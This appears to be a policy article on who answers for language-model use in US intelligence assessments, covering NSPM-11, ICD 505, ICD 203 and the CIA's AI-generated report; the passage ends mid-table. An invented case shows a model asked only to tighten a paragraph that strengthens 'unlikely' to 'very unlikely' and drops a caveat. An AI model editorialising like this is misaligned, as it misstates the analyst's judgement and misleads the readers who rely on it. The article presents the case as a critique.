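# Accountability for language models in classified intelligence work

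## How intelligence assessments are made and where language models enter

Intelligence agencies collect information about foreign governments, armed groups and events, and their analysts turn it into judgements for policymakers and military commanders. In the United States, the 18 agencies and offices that do this work form the intelligence community, which the Director of National Intelligence coordinates. The community's main written product is the assessment, a finished document that states what analysts think is happening or is likely to happen. Analysts base it on raw reports, such as an agent's account of a meeting, an intercepted call or a satellite image.

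Officers with security clearances (official findings that a person may see secret material) now use language models on classified networks to search and summarise intelligence reports, and to draft and edit assessments. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to answer questions, summarise and write in ordinary language. If a sentence in an assessment later proves wrong, or stronger than its sources justified, someone should be able to find out how it got there and who let it through. Using a model makes that harder. Opinions differ on whether the burden should fall on commanders and agency heads, on analysts and their professional standards, on technical controls in the software, or on overseers outside the agencies.

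### What accountability requires

Accountability means that a named person must explain a decision to someone who can examine the evidence and impose consequences.

The person who answers for an assessment might be the analyst who wrote it, the manager who approved it or the head of the agency that issued it. They might answer to a supervisor, an inspector general (an agency's internal investigator) or a committee of Congress. What each person answers for needs careful definition, because an analyst can fairly answer for misreading a report but hardly for the agency's choice of model. The evidence consists of the source reports, the drafts and some record of who changed what. The consequences range from correcting the paper to losing a job.

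An arrangement can have most of these parts and still fail. A general may sincerely accept responsibility for everything his command's software produces, but others cannot test his explanation unless they can see the drafts. Officers can also be punished without being held accountable. Julia Curlee (2026), who held analytic leadership posts at the CIA and briefed the Vice President, describes a campaign of firings and clearance revocations that is teaching officers to keep quiet. By her account, the consequences are severe, but officers do not face them for failing to justify a judgement with evidence.

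Martin's *AI and Expertise*, an article that the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published under a pen name, says that decision-makers delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service because they cannot attend a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect a missile site themselves. The reader of an assessment therefore can't check it the way a newspaper reader might check a story. She relies on the people who made it and on whatever checks they went through before it reached her.

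### From question to briefing

Public descriptions of those checks are patchy. One of the more detailed is *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington nonprofit. It came out of workshops SCSP held with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Other sources cover the National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal product, which gives the agencies' joint view.

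Work starts with tasking, the decision about what to find out. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), one of its senior officials manages the framework that ranks the intelligence community's priorities. Individual questions come from policymakers, or from analysts who notice a change worth reporting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* explains that a senior executive official, a senior military officer or the chair of a congressional committee can request a National Intelligence Estimate, and that the Director of National Intelligence authorises it. A National Intelligence Officer, the senior specialist on a region or subject, then writes terms of reference that set the key questions, drafting duties and timetable. The officer circulates these terms to the agencies for comment, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence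 Estimates*.

The next stage is search, in which analysts read new reporting every day and weigh it against what they already believe. Nobody signs anything at this stage, but it does much to shape the draft, since a report the analyst never opens can't influence it. Practitioners at the SCSP workshops warned against filtering reports too well, because they thought analysts acquire expertise partly by reading material that is only loosely relevant.

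The analyst then drafts the paper, settling on a central argument, picking a few strong pieces of evidence and setting out the logic that joins them. An ordinary paper may be one person's work. One or more analysts from ODNI or an agency write the first draft of an estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*.

The draft then goes through coordination, in which other teams and agencies with a stake in the subject can object to it. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) describes how this usually works for the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI body that produces the estimates. An expert at the CIA or another agency writes a paper, and analysts at a dozen or so other agencies comment on it. This can be slow. According to an account carried by OODA Loop, the Council began roundtables in October 2006 on the terms of reference for an estimate on terrorist threats to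 the US homeland. It sent out a draft the following May, ahead of several days of meetings. Officers from the CIA's clandestine service, the FBI and other collectors checked that the draft used their sources properly.

SCSP places supervisory review after coordination, although a manager will often have seen the draft before it leaves the building. Supervisors, managers and professional editors read the draft, and executives also read important papers. Editors focus mostly on style, but they may be the first readers without deep knowledge of the subject, which makes them good at spotting ambiguous sentences.

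Sign-off is reasonably clear for a National Intelligence Estimate, the highest-level assessment. Senior officials from all the agencies coordinate it, and the agency heads then formally consider it. Sign-off is less clear for ordinary assessments. SCSP lists the reviewers by job but does not identify an official whose signature releases the paper. It also points out that an assessment, unlike an academic article, counts as the work of an organisation or the whole intelligence community rather than its author. This convention protects analysts from pressure, but it also means that the "named person" in the definition of accountability may be hard to identify.

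Dissemination delivers the finished paper to readers, through a secure website or in person. The best-known product is the President's Daily Brief. According to ODNI, its Mission Integration directorate produces the Brief with material from the CIA and other agencies, and also leads the National Intelligence Council. In 2025 the Director, Tulsi Gabbard, moved the Brief's staff from the CIA to ODNI, which Fox News' *DNI Tulsi Gabbard refers alleged intel leakers for prosecution* reported as streamlining. Axios reported that she had also tightened her office's review of the Council's papers. Intelligence officials feared that her team would skew the judgements towards its politics, while her team said that officials were already skewing them in the opposite direction.

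The last step is often a conversation in which a briefer, as Curlee once was, talks a senior official through the material and answers questions. A briefer who turns "unlikely" into "I wouldn't worry about it" has changed the assessment without leaving a draft that shows the change.

Intelligence assessments left out much of the reasoning behind them even before analysts used language models. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion piece, argues that the most important parts of an analyst's work, such as the rival hypotheses and the weighing of biased sources, do not accompany the finished document.

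### What a model does, and at which steps

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. It then produces answers the same way, one piece at a time, based on the instruction and the words so far. This procedure doesn't require the model to look up facts, so it can write a fluent, confident sentence that no document supports, a failure engineers call hallucination.

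The usual remedy is retrieval. When an officer asks a question, a search system finds relevant documents in a database and passes the best matches to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. This is important on a classified network because a commercial model has not learned from secret reports and can use them only if a system fetches them. Retrieval also gives the officer documents to check the answer against. However, the search may miss an important report, or the model may misstate a report that the search found.

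The table lists the production steps alongside the uses that SCSP's workshops described and those the CIA has since announced. Some of these uses are still plans.

| Step | Who acts or approves | What a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Policymakers ask; the Director of National Intelligence authorises an estimate | Suggest topics from recent changes or readers' likely interests |
| Search | The analyst | Sort incoming reports, search, summarise, translate |
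| Drafting | The analyst or a drafting team | Outline, test an argument, draft key judgements |
| Coordination | Analysts and senior officials at other agencies | Little public detail |
| Review | Supervisors, editors, executives; agency heads for an estimate | Edit for clarity and house style, check classification, compare a draft with standards |
| Dissemination and briefing | ODNI for the President's Daily Brief; the briefer in the room | Answer readers' questions from finished papers, recast a paper for another audience |

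Even seemingly clerical tasks such as summarising and translating involve choices about what to keep and how firmly to state it. Drafting and review are more sensitive because a person currently takes responsibility for the wording at those steps. If an agency uses the same model to write a key judgement and to check it against the community's analytic standards, the check provides little independent review.

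Practitioners at the SCSP workshops worried about the last row. When a policymaker asks a chatbot a question and gets an answer drawn from finished assessments, the answer is new text that no editor or manager has seen. The practitioners wanted such answers to meet the same standards as human work. Technologists at the workshops tended to see the chatbot as a natural extension of letting readers search the archive.

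### What the agencies have disclosed

Intelligence agencies were cautious about generative AI in 2024. SCSP found that analytic managers in the United States and Australia had banned it or severely limited its use, and that the tools they did allow had narrow jobs such as summarising documents. The CIA had built Osiris, a system for the whole intelligence community to use on open-source material, which anyone can lawfully obtain. In an interview published by SecurityWeek, a CIA official confirmed that Osiris was the only large language model the agency had disclosed using agency-wide.

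Meanwhile, suppliers were bringing commercial models onto classified clouds. In May 2024, Microsoft said it had placed OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud for US intelligence agencies that is cut off from the internet. That November, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Anthropic's Claude models would run on a Palantir system approved for data up to the secret level. These announcements show that the models were on offer, but not how many analysts used them or for what.

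The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, has said more publicly about automating its products than most agencies. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the agency was circulating products made without human hands, some of them at the highest levels of government. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that each carries the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), with a grid showing whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product or did both. Software also fills in the label. Whitworth was describing imagery products, not political judgements written by a language model, and he said that a human may need to double-check products used for targeting, warning and safe navigation. The label provides readers with one piece of the evidence needed for accountability, and the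 CIA has announced nothing like it for text.

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave the fullest statement about text on 9 April 2026, at an SCSP event in Washington. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. Ellis said that within a couple of years every CIA analytic platform would have AI "coworkers", which would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards (the profession's standards for sound method) and flag trends for analysts to look at. He expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision.

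The figure of 300 needs some caution because it covers translation and the processing of large datasets as well as analysis, and because Ellis was describing projects the agency had tested. There is no public count of how many involve language models or how many analysts now rely on them.

Later statements have mostly been about speed. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told an Amazon Web Services audience on 30 June 2026 that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went. According to the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), the agency had made nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months, partly by delegating authority to the lowest possible level. Delegation may well be good management, but it also spreads purchasing decisions across many more people, any of whom might later have to explain them. Ratcliffe added that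 "only people can decide which path to follow", but did not specify which decisions he meant.

Major General Robert Kinney, chief AI officer at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the armed forces, said that a recent purchase had taken 40 days. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's summary of the April event, also reports that US Indo-Pacific Command pairs technical experts with operational staff to field tools such as ChatDIA in as little as three months. It does not detail how ChatDIA is used in written assessments. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) cites press reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, planned a new mission centre for AI. The reorganisation was due to start in October 2026 and reach full capacity in January 2027. Collins links the wider push to a June 2026 presidential memorandum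 that ordered the agencies to buy and deploy AI faster.

None of these statements gives an error rate or the number of assessments that a model has helped to write.

### The CIA's AI-generated report

Ellis's claim of a "first" spread quickly and became stronger in news coverage. Politico's story, which Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026) reposts, called the document the agency's first "autonomous" intelligence report. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called it "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said that no human was involved. SCSP, which hosted the event, made a weaker claim in its summary, saying that the CIA had generated its first "AI-assisted" report.

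An AI-assisted report could be one in which an analyst chose the sources, asked for a draft and rewrote half of it, whereas a report made without human involvement would have had no analyst or reviewer. None of these accounts quotes Ellis on the document itself. Speaking about the wider programme, he said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that human beings would make the key decisions. Those remarks concern the agency's plans and don't establish how it made this particular report. The claim that nobody was involved is therefore unsupported, though it could still be true.

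The type of document is also uncertain. An "intelligence report" can be a raw report that passes on what a source said, or a finished assessment that contains judgements. Using a machine to format an agent's account raises very different problems from using one to forecast a coup. Legaltech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a blogger's write-up of the speech, credits the report to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs agents. That would suggest a raw report, but nobody has confirmed this.

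The CIA has not disclosed the report's subject, which model wrote it or what material the model drew on. It also has not said whether anyone reviewed the text, who approved its release or whether it reached a policymaker. Opinions at the same event varied, and Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued that analysts should experiment widely but keep unrefined output away from policymakers. If the report was an internal trial, it was consistent with his advice. If it went to the White House, someone who has not been publicly identified decided it was ready.

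### An invented example: will the port close?

A small case, invented for the purpose, shows what can happen at the editing step. An analyst must judge whether a foreign government will close a port in the next 30 days. She has three reports. A source with a good record says that port officials are still assigning berths for next month, but that report is three weeks old. A second-hand account has ministers discussing a closure. An untested source says that dockworkers have heard the port will shut. She writes:

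> We judge that the government is unlikely to close the port in the next 30 days. A source with a good record reports that port officials are still assigning berths for next month. Two other reports, one second-hand and one from an untested source, point to a closure. Our judgement rests mainly on the first report, which is three weeks old.

She asks a language model to tighten the paragraph, and it returns this:

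> We judge that the government is very unlikely to close the port in the next 30 days. A source with a good record reports that port officials are still assigning berths for next month. Two other reports, one second-hand and one from an untested source, suggest that the port will close.

The new version is 46 words long, down from 63, and it reads better. All but two of the edits are harmless. One of the two changes "unlikely" to "very unlikely", which lowers the stated chance of closure from 20–45 per cent to 5–20 per cent on the scale in the US analytic standards. The other removes the caveat about the age of the main report.

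Both changes are editorialising, meaning changes to a text's emphasis, certainty, selection or judgement that neither the sources nor the analyst called for. Removing the caveat also makes the stronger wording seem justified, because a careful reader who saw the caveat might wonder why the analyst was so sure. A naval planner who would have prepared an alternative route at one chance in three may not do so at one in ten. If the analyst's manager opens only the second version, she sees a clear paragraph that describes its sources correctly, with no sign that an earlier version was less certain.

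## The view that commanders and agency heads should answer for AI use

If only the analyst in the port example answers for the words "very unlikely", her agency will have blamed someone with little control over the software. She asked for the edit and should have checked it. But she didn't choose the model, decide whether it would highlight its changes, or set the deadline that made a quick edit tempting. Her agency's leaders made those decisions or picked the people who did. Supporters of command accountability conclude that the people with authority over how an agency uses a tool should be responsible for its mistakes, because they can make the changes that prevent the next one.

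They also make a democratic argument. Intelligence agencies work in secret, so voters control them mainly by electing a President, who appoints the agencies' heads and can dismiss them. If an outside expert or a software company could overrule those heads, it would have authority that nobody voted to give it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (June 2026) traces the chain of command from the American people, through "their elected President", to the warfighter.

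Holding a commander responsible also rules out the excuse that the machine did it. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that operators and their superiors, rather than the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. The official was discussing weapons, but the point applies equally to statements in an intelligence assessment.

Finally, someone has to weigh the risk of a model's errors against the harm of delaying its use. Six months of testing might reveal that a model overstates judgements, but analysts who can't keep up with incoming reports also make mistakes during those months. A commander who expects blame for both kinds of mistake has reason to test a tool properly without delaying it indefinitely.

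### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump made this view official policy on 5 June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. The memorandum covers the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the intelligence community and other agencies that use national security systems, meaning government computer systems for intelligence, military or classified work.

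The memorandum has four "pillars". Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under adaptation, they should start with commercial or open-source AI, and customise it or build their own where security or the mission rules that out. Assurance requires testing to confirm that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and bars suppliers from disabling or altering a model without the government's approval. Accountability forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy.

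Some of the definitions apply directly to written assessments. The chain of command is a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control, so a model cannot be part of it. Controllability is the ability to monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and to correct it when necessary. In the port case, the agency would have this ability if it could notice the editing tool strengthening judgements and then fix or withdraw the tool. An agency that can do this might well lack steerability, which is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. Here, steerability would mean that engineers could train the tool to leave words of probability alone.

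Under NSPM-11, commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for making sure that "these obligations" are met at every level of command. The obligations are those in the same paragraph, which cover speech, bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy, but not accuracy. An assessment can overstate the evidence about a foreign port without involving censorship or surveillance of Americans. The requirement for reliable systems is in the assurance pillar, which applies to "the national security enterprise" as a whole and does not name an official. Agency heads may still answer for bad assessments under their general duties, which predate NSPM-11.

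Some summaries describe the memorandum imprecisely. The Small Wars Journal (2026), for instance, describes commanders at every level as "personally accountable", but the word "personally" does not appear in the memorandum.

NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and recovering from a system's malfunctions, loss of performance or data leaks. The term appears nowhere else in the public text, so officials have no public instruction from the President about who must carry out such a response.

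### The September and October deadlines

Agencies still had to write most of the detailed rules when Trump signed the memorandum. He set deadlines of 90 days for some documents and 120 days for others. These are the duties that most affect intelligence work:

| Due in 2026 | Duty | Responsible officials |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Governance policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements | Committee on National Security Systems; White House budget director |
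| 3 September | Classified annex | Not specified |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| 3 October | Strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War; NSA director |
| 3 October | Training curriculum on AI for national security staff | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War |
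| 3 October | Review of buying procedures, to bring in new models faster | Secretary of War; Director of National Intelligence; agency heads |

The governance policy matters most for accountability because it should specify what agencies must record and report. Each agency must then align its own rules with the policy and review them every year.

It is not publicly clear which of these deadlines the officials met. There is no obvious public sign of the governance policy, the testing methods or the curriculum, but that is weak evidence that anyone missed a deadline. The annex was meant to be secret. The testing methods only had to reach two White House officials by 3 October, and the memorandum allows them to stay classified.

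A week after NSPM-11, Trump re-established the committee in charge of the governance policy through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which deals with the cybersecurity of national security systems. He also gave the committee 30 days to revise its operating procedures, 60 to produce a roadmap and 90 to review every policy it had issued that was still in effect. Its four members represent the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the budget director and the NSA. The CIA's director can only recommend an adviser, even though the CIA plans to put AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms.

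NSPM-11 cancelled the previous presidential rules immediately but allowed 90 days for their replacement, so agencies had only their own internal policies and existing law to go by for up to three months, or longer if the committee was late. According to the White House fact sheet, the Department of War had already announced agreements in May to put the products of eight AI companies on its classified networks. ISOO's *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), a March notice from the office that oversees the government's classification system, had acknowledged that agencies often adopt AI faster than officials can write guidance for it.

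### How much changed from 2024

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess NSPM-11 separately, and both broadly favour its idea of accountability. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, finds "more continuity than change" once the rhetoric is set aside. He points out that experts from both parties have argued for years that human commanders should answer for military AI.

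He is right about the principle. NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's policy, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. That memorandum also called for the military to use AI within a "responsible human chain of command and control" and left officials' existing responsibilities in place. But the differences are larger in the detailed rules, which were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

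| | Framework of October 2024 | Public text of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, including sending out analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Seven listed examples, including AI as the sole means of producing and disseminating finished analysis; these required risk assessments, realistic tests and human oversight | No such category; general testing requirements for all AI |
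| Inventories | Yearly list of high-impact uses, sent to the President's national security adviser | None for AI uses |
| Waivers | An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, renewably, and had to report it within three days | Only for keeping a supplier whose contract the agency would otherwise have to end |
| Reporting | At least yearly reports on AI oversight to agency heads, public where possible; yearly public totals of waivers | Left to the new governance policy |

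This comparison is a little unfair to NSPM-11, because the earlier framework was finished and NSPM-11 orders officials to write one. Some of the earlier framework's provisions may return, since the new governance policy should be consistent, to the extent appropriate, with the budget office's rules for civilian agencies. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), those rules require risk management for high-impact AI and a chief AI officer in each agency.

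The rules on machine-written intelligence are less likely to return by that route, because civilian agencies have little reason to regulate finished intelligence. The 2024 framework allowed an agency to send out an assessment written entirely by AI if the agency warned readers and followed the safeguards for high-impact uses. The CIA announced its AI-generated report in April 2026, while NSM-25 was still formally in force. If the report was finished analysis and rested solely on a model's output, its readers should have received a warning. The CIA has not disclosed whether they did.

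The framework would have helped less with the port paragraph. An analyst wrote the original judgement and a model edited it, so the paper was not "based solely on AI outputs". The edit might still have counted as high-impact under a broader clause covering AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision that risks national security, but that would be a strained reading. NSM-25 came closer to addressing the problem by directing the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department to review their policies for "threats to analytic integrity when employing AI tools". The public text of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent instruction.

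The two administrations also divided responsibility differently. The 2024 framework directed agencies to hold developers, operators and users accountable for what each had contributed to an AI system's decisions, and to identify who assessed its risks. NSPM-11 assigns responsibility by rank. After a failure, an investigator would probably want to know both who was in charge, which is easier to establish, and who contributed what, which usually better explains what went wrong.

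### Intelligence Community Directive 505

Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505) ranks below the presidential memoranda and sets more detailed rules for the intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

Under ICD 505, the Director appoints a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, and each agency head appoints one for their own agency. The community-wide officer chairs a council of the agencies' officers, joined by nine advisers from areas such as data, security, finance and civil liberties. The council gives advice and shares good practice, but each agency decides whether a particular model suits a particular job.

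Each agency must enter all its models in a central registry once the community's chief AI officer has designated one. Agencies must also audit their systems periodically, watch for unexpected changes in performance and, as far as practicable, keep data traceable from a model's inputs to its outputs. They must keep an inventory of restricted uses and report any waiver of a safeguard within three days. An agency must give at least 30 days' notice before changing a system in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency's work.

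ICD 505 went further than the 2024 framework by requiring agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. The NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label fits this rule. The rule is harder to apply when a model changes only a few words in an analyst's paragraph. The edit is small by word count, but if it changes a probability, a naval planner who relied on that probability might consider the influence substantial.

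Under the directive, intelligence personnel "remain responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI. That wording covers the agency head as well as the analyst, though it most obviously describes the analyst's work. Each agency must also set up a process, through its chief AI officer, for identifying who is accountable when a system's output is inaccurate or unexpected. The directive does not specify who that should be, so one agency could blame the user while another blames the official who approved the tool.

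Another limitation is that the directive doesn't require anyone outside the agency to see its audit results. The agency conducts the audits, and its own staff must be able to verify the results. Privacy officials do, however, report to the Director on AI oversight every year.

It is unclear whether ICD 505 is still in force. The new administration kept it at first, as ODNI amended it to reflect Trump's January 2025 orders on diversity programmes and related subjects. NSPM-11 is a more serious threat to it, because Trump cancelled NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", and ICD 505 takes its use restrictions and minimum safeguards from NSM-25 and the framework. ODNI also hosts the directive on its archive website. However, Haines issued it under the National Security Act, a 2022 statute and a long-standing executive order on intelligence, and NSPM-11 repealed none of these. Most plausibly, the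 officers, registry and audits remain until ODNI replaces them, while the sections that import the 2024 safeguards no longer have anything to import. Only ODNI can settle the question, and it does not appear to have done so publicly.

### What Congress requires

A President can cancel a predecessor's memorandum but not a statute, so the AI duties in 50 U.S.C. 3334m remained in force after the change of memorandum. The law, which PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces with its amendments, requires the Director of National Intelligence to set AI policy for the intelligence community and to review or revise it every year. Each agency head must also name a senior official as chief AI officer.

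Congress required the policy to include minimum guidelines for judging a model's performance, such as when to retrain or retire it, how to enforce performance goals in contracts, how to audit it and what documents an auditor should receive. The Director had until 22 December 2024 to establish the policy. Haines signed ICD 505 less than four weeks after that deadline, cited the same law as part of her authority and reused some of its wording on training data. If ICD 505 was at least part of her response to Congress, a successor could not drop it without replacing it.

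Congress strengthened the law in December 2025. It told the Director to apply the policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments, which include the commercial language models now on classified clouds. It also required the community's chief AI officer, or another officer chosen by the Director, to set testing standards in proportion to risk. The statute's only examples are machine translation and recognising objects in images, but its wording is broad enough to include summarising reports and drafting judgements.

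A separate provision in the same 2025 act requires each agency head to track and evaluate how well the agency's AI performs, including its accountability. This is probably better support than NSPM-11 for the view that leaders should answer for AI, because it gives a named official a duty that covers performance in general, and the official can't meet it without collecting some evidence. But Congress did not require agency heads to publish the results.

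### Whether commanders have reason to be careful

The argument from incentives assumes that a commander will find out when a tool has caused a mistake. That assumption is reasonable for a weapon that hits the wrong building, but poor for estimates of probability. Suppose the true chance that the port would close was 30 per cent, in line with the analyst's original "unlikely". The port would still stay open seven times out of ten, and the model's "very unlikely" would then seem more accurate, so a commander who judged the tool by results alone would usually be pleased with it. To notice the problem, someone would have to compare drafts or check a large number of past forecasts against events.

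NSPM-11 also gives commanders a strong reason to hurry. They must adopt the best models "without delay", and their superiors can count the models they have bought much more easily than the errors in their assessments. A director who holds back a popular drafting tool for more testing therefore risks being seen as slow, while the errors that testing prevents will mostly go unnoticed.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, replies in his half of the Nguyen and Horowitz piece that NSPM-11 treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. An agency should test a system before using it, monitor it while it runs and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. He argues that because the government depends on technology it did not design and can't replace, it has to build its own means of checking what it buys. This is a sensible answer if the checks exist. But Nguyen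 accepts that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and NSPM-11 had only just ordered several of the means he lists, including standard tests and a dedicated test range.

Nguyen wants independent evaluation, but NSPM-11 assigns the testing methods to the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. They may be independent of the office that wants a new tool, but not of the chain of command, which has instructions to adopt AI quickly.

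Horowitz thinks accountability through the chain of command works only if those who enforce it respect institutional checks and balances, and he does not trust this White House to do so. His objection is especially strong for intelligence assessments, because superiors sometimes want a particular answer. An agency head who would rather tell the President that a port is "very unlikely" to close will not mind if an editing tool happens to strengthen the judgement. If he is also the person who answers for the tool, he would decide whether the change was an error while benefiting from it.

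Despite their differences, Nguyen and Horowitz both think the President's memorandum is not enough by itself and want Congress involved. Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's accountability and assurance measures into law and fund independent evaluation. Horowitz wants lawmakers to keep watching national security uses of AI through the annual defence bill.

The administration was more thorough about cybersecurity. In NSPM-12, Trump made agency heads accountable for defending their national security systems and gave other officials ways to check on them. The NSA director develops measures of performance, each agency keeps an inventory of its systems, and agencies must report security incidents above a set threshold. These requirements produce evidence that can contradict an agency head who claims that all is well. The public text of NSPM-11 has nothing comparable for the quality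 of AI output, and a misleading edit on a secure network would not count as a security incident.

People outside government cannot use NSPM-11 to fill this gap. Its final section states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or its officials. The clause is standard, and the 2024 framework had a similar one. An analyst who believes her agency has broken the memorandum, or an American whose privacy it was meant to protect, would therefore need to sue under some other law. This is one reason that civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center regard the memorandum's protections as "lip service" (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

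### When many officials share responsibility

If the port does close with a ship inside, the agency's director might ask who was responsible for the words "very unlikely". The analyst asked only for a tighter paragraph. Her manager approved a clear text that cited its sources correctly. The agency's chief AI officer had approved the model for editing after it passed the required tests, and the officials who wrote those tests had focused on security and on whether models invented facts. A purchasing officer had bought it quickly, as instructed. The supplier had trained it to write concise, confident prose because most customers like that. The model can't answer for the wording, and each of the people involved can honestly say they did their job properly.

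Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Organisations had it long before AI, for example in coordinated intelligence papers. A language model makes it worse in one respect. Someone can ask a human editor why she changed a word, but the explanation a model gives when asked may not describe what actually caused its edit.

ICD 505 shows how widely responsibility can spread. It lists 24 duties for the community's chief AI officer, 21 for the head of each agency and 13 more for three other officials, and most of them are useful. It also makes the chief AI officer "the accountable official" for carrying out the directive, which is clearer than most policies. But the officer answers for whether the system of rules works, which is different from answering for whether a particular sentence was right.

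The strongest point in favour of command accountability is that the agency head answers for the result, however many people contributed to it. The head then has a strong reason to make clear who is responsible for what at lower levels. Navies have long treated captains in much the same way, holding them responsible when their ship runs aground even if they were asleep at the time.

A grounding is hard to miss, however, and usually involves only one ship. An agency may produce thousands of papers with small edits. No President would dismiss a CIA director over a single word such as "very", so the threat of dismissal isn't credible for everyday errors. If nobody has defined what the people lower down answer for, either the analyst will probably take the blame, because her name is on the draft, or nobody will.

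Under the National Security Act, the Director of National Intelligence can conduct an accountability review of an agency or its staff after a failure, either on the Director's own initiative or when a congressional intelligence committee asks. Intelligence Community Directive 111 covers these reviews. The Director sends the findings to the agency's head and can recommend discipline, including dismissal. An agency head who rejects a recommendation must tell the intelligence committees why.

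This comes closer to the full definition of accountability than anything in NSPM-11, because someone other than the agency head examines the evidence and Congress hears about a refusal to act. The law predates language models and makes no special provision for them, but a failure involving one would qualify like any other. A Director who ordered a review of the port assessment would need both the analyst's original paragraph and the edited version, but might find that the agency had kept only the edited version.

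## The view that analytic standards should apply to text a model writes

A Director reviewing the port assessment would also need a standard to judge it by. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) already sets out what an assessment must do, and it makes no exception for papers drafted with software. Supporters of this approach conclude that AI calls for few new rules. They say the analyst who submits a paper should make sure it meets the standards and answer for it if it doesn't, regardless of which sentences a model wrote.

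Analysts have always relied on other people's words. A translator chooses the English for an intercepted call, a colleague drafts the background paragraph, and an editor shortens it. A translator's mistake misleads the reader as badly as the analyst's own would, so it makes sense to hold the finished paper to one standard, regardless of who or what wrote each part. A single standard also avoids arguments about how much of a paragraph a machine wrote. And it makes someone responsible who has read the sources and can tell that "very unlikely" is too strong, which an agency's director usually can't.

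McMahon (2024) argues in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that analytic standards should apply to text a model writes. McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, wrote the report as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. In his view, the human analyst must remain responsible for the assessment and accountable for it to the decision-makers who read it.

ICD 203 requires each agency head to make sure that the agency's products apply the analytic standards properly. That duty covers accuracy, which the accountability paragraph of NSPM-11 does not.

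### What Directive 203 requires

The standards followed a 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes that proved badly wrong. In 2004, as McMahon recounts, Congress ordered ODNI to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. ODNI issued the first version of the directive in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had several small amendments.

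It contains five standards. Analysts must be objective, which includes being aware of their own assumptions and considering contrary information. They must not shape a judgement to favour a policy or an audience. Their work must arrive in time to be useful, and it must draw on all the relevant information available. The fifth standard consists of nine rules of tradecraft, under which an assessment should:

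1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, including their age;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgements;
3. separate information from assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternative explanations or outcomes;
5. address the reader's needs and the implications of its findings;
6. argue clearly and logically, acknowledging significant contrary information;
7. explain how its judgements differ from, or agree with, earlier ones;
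8. make the most accurate judgements possible;
9. use visual information where it helps.

The second rule includes the probability scale. An analyst who states a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
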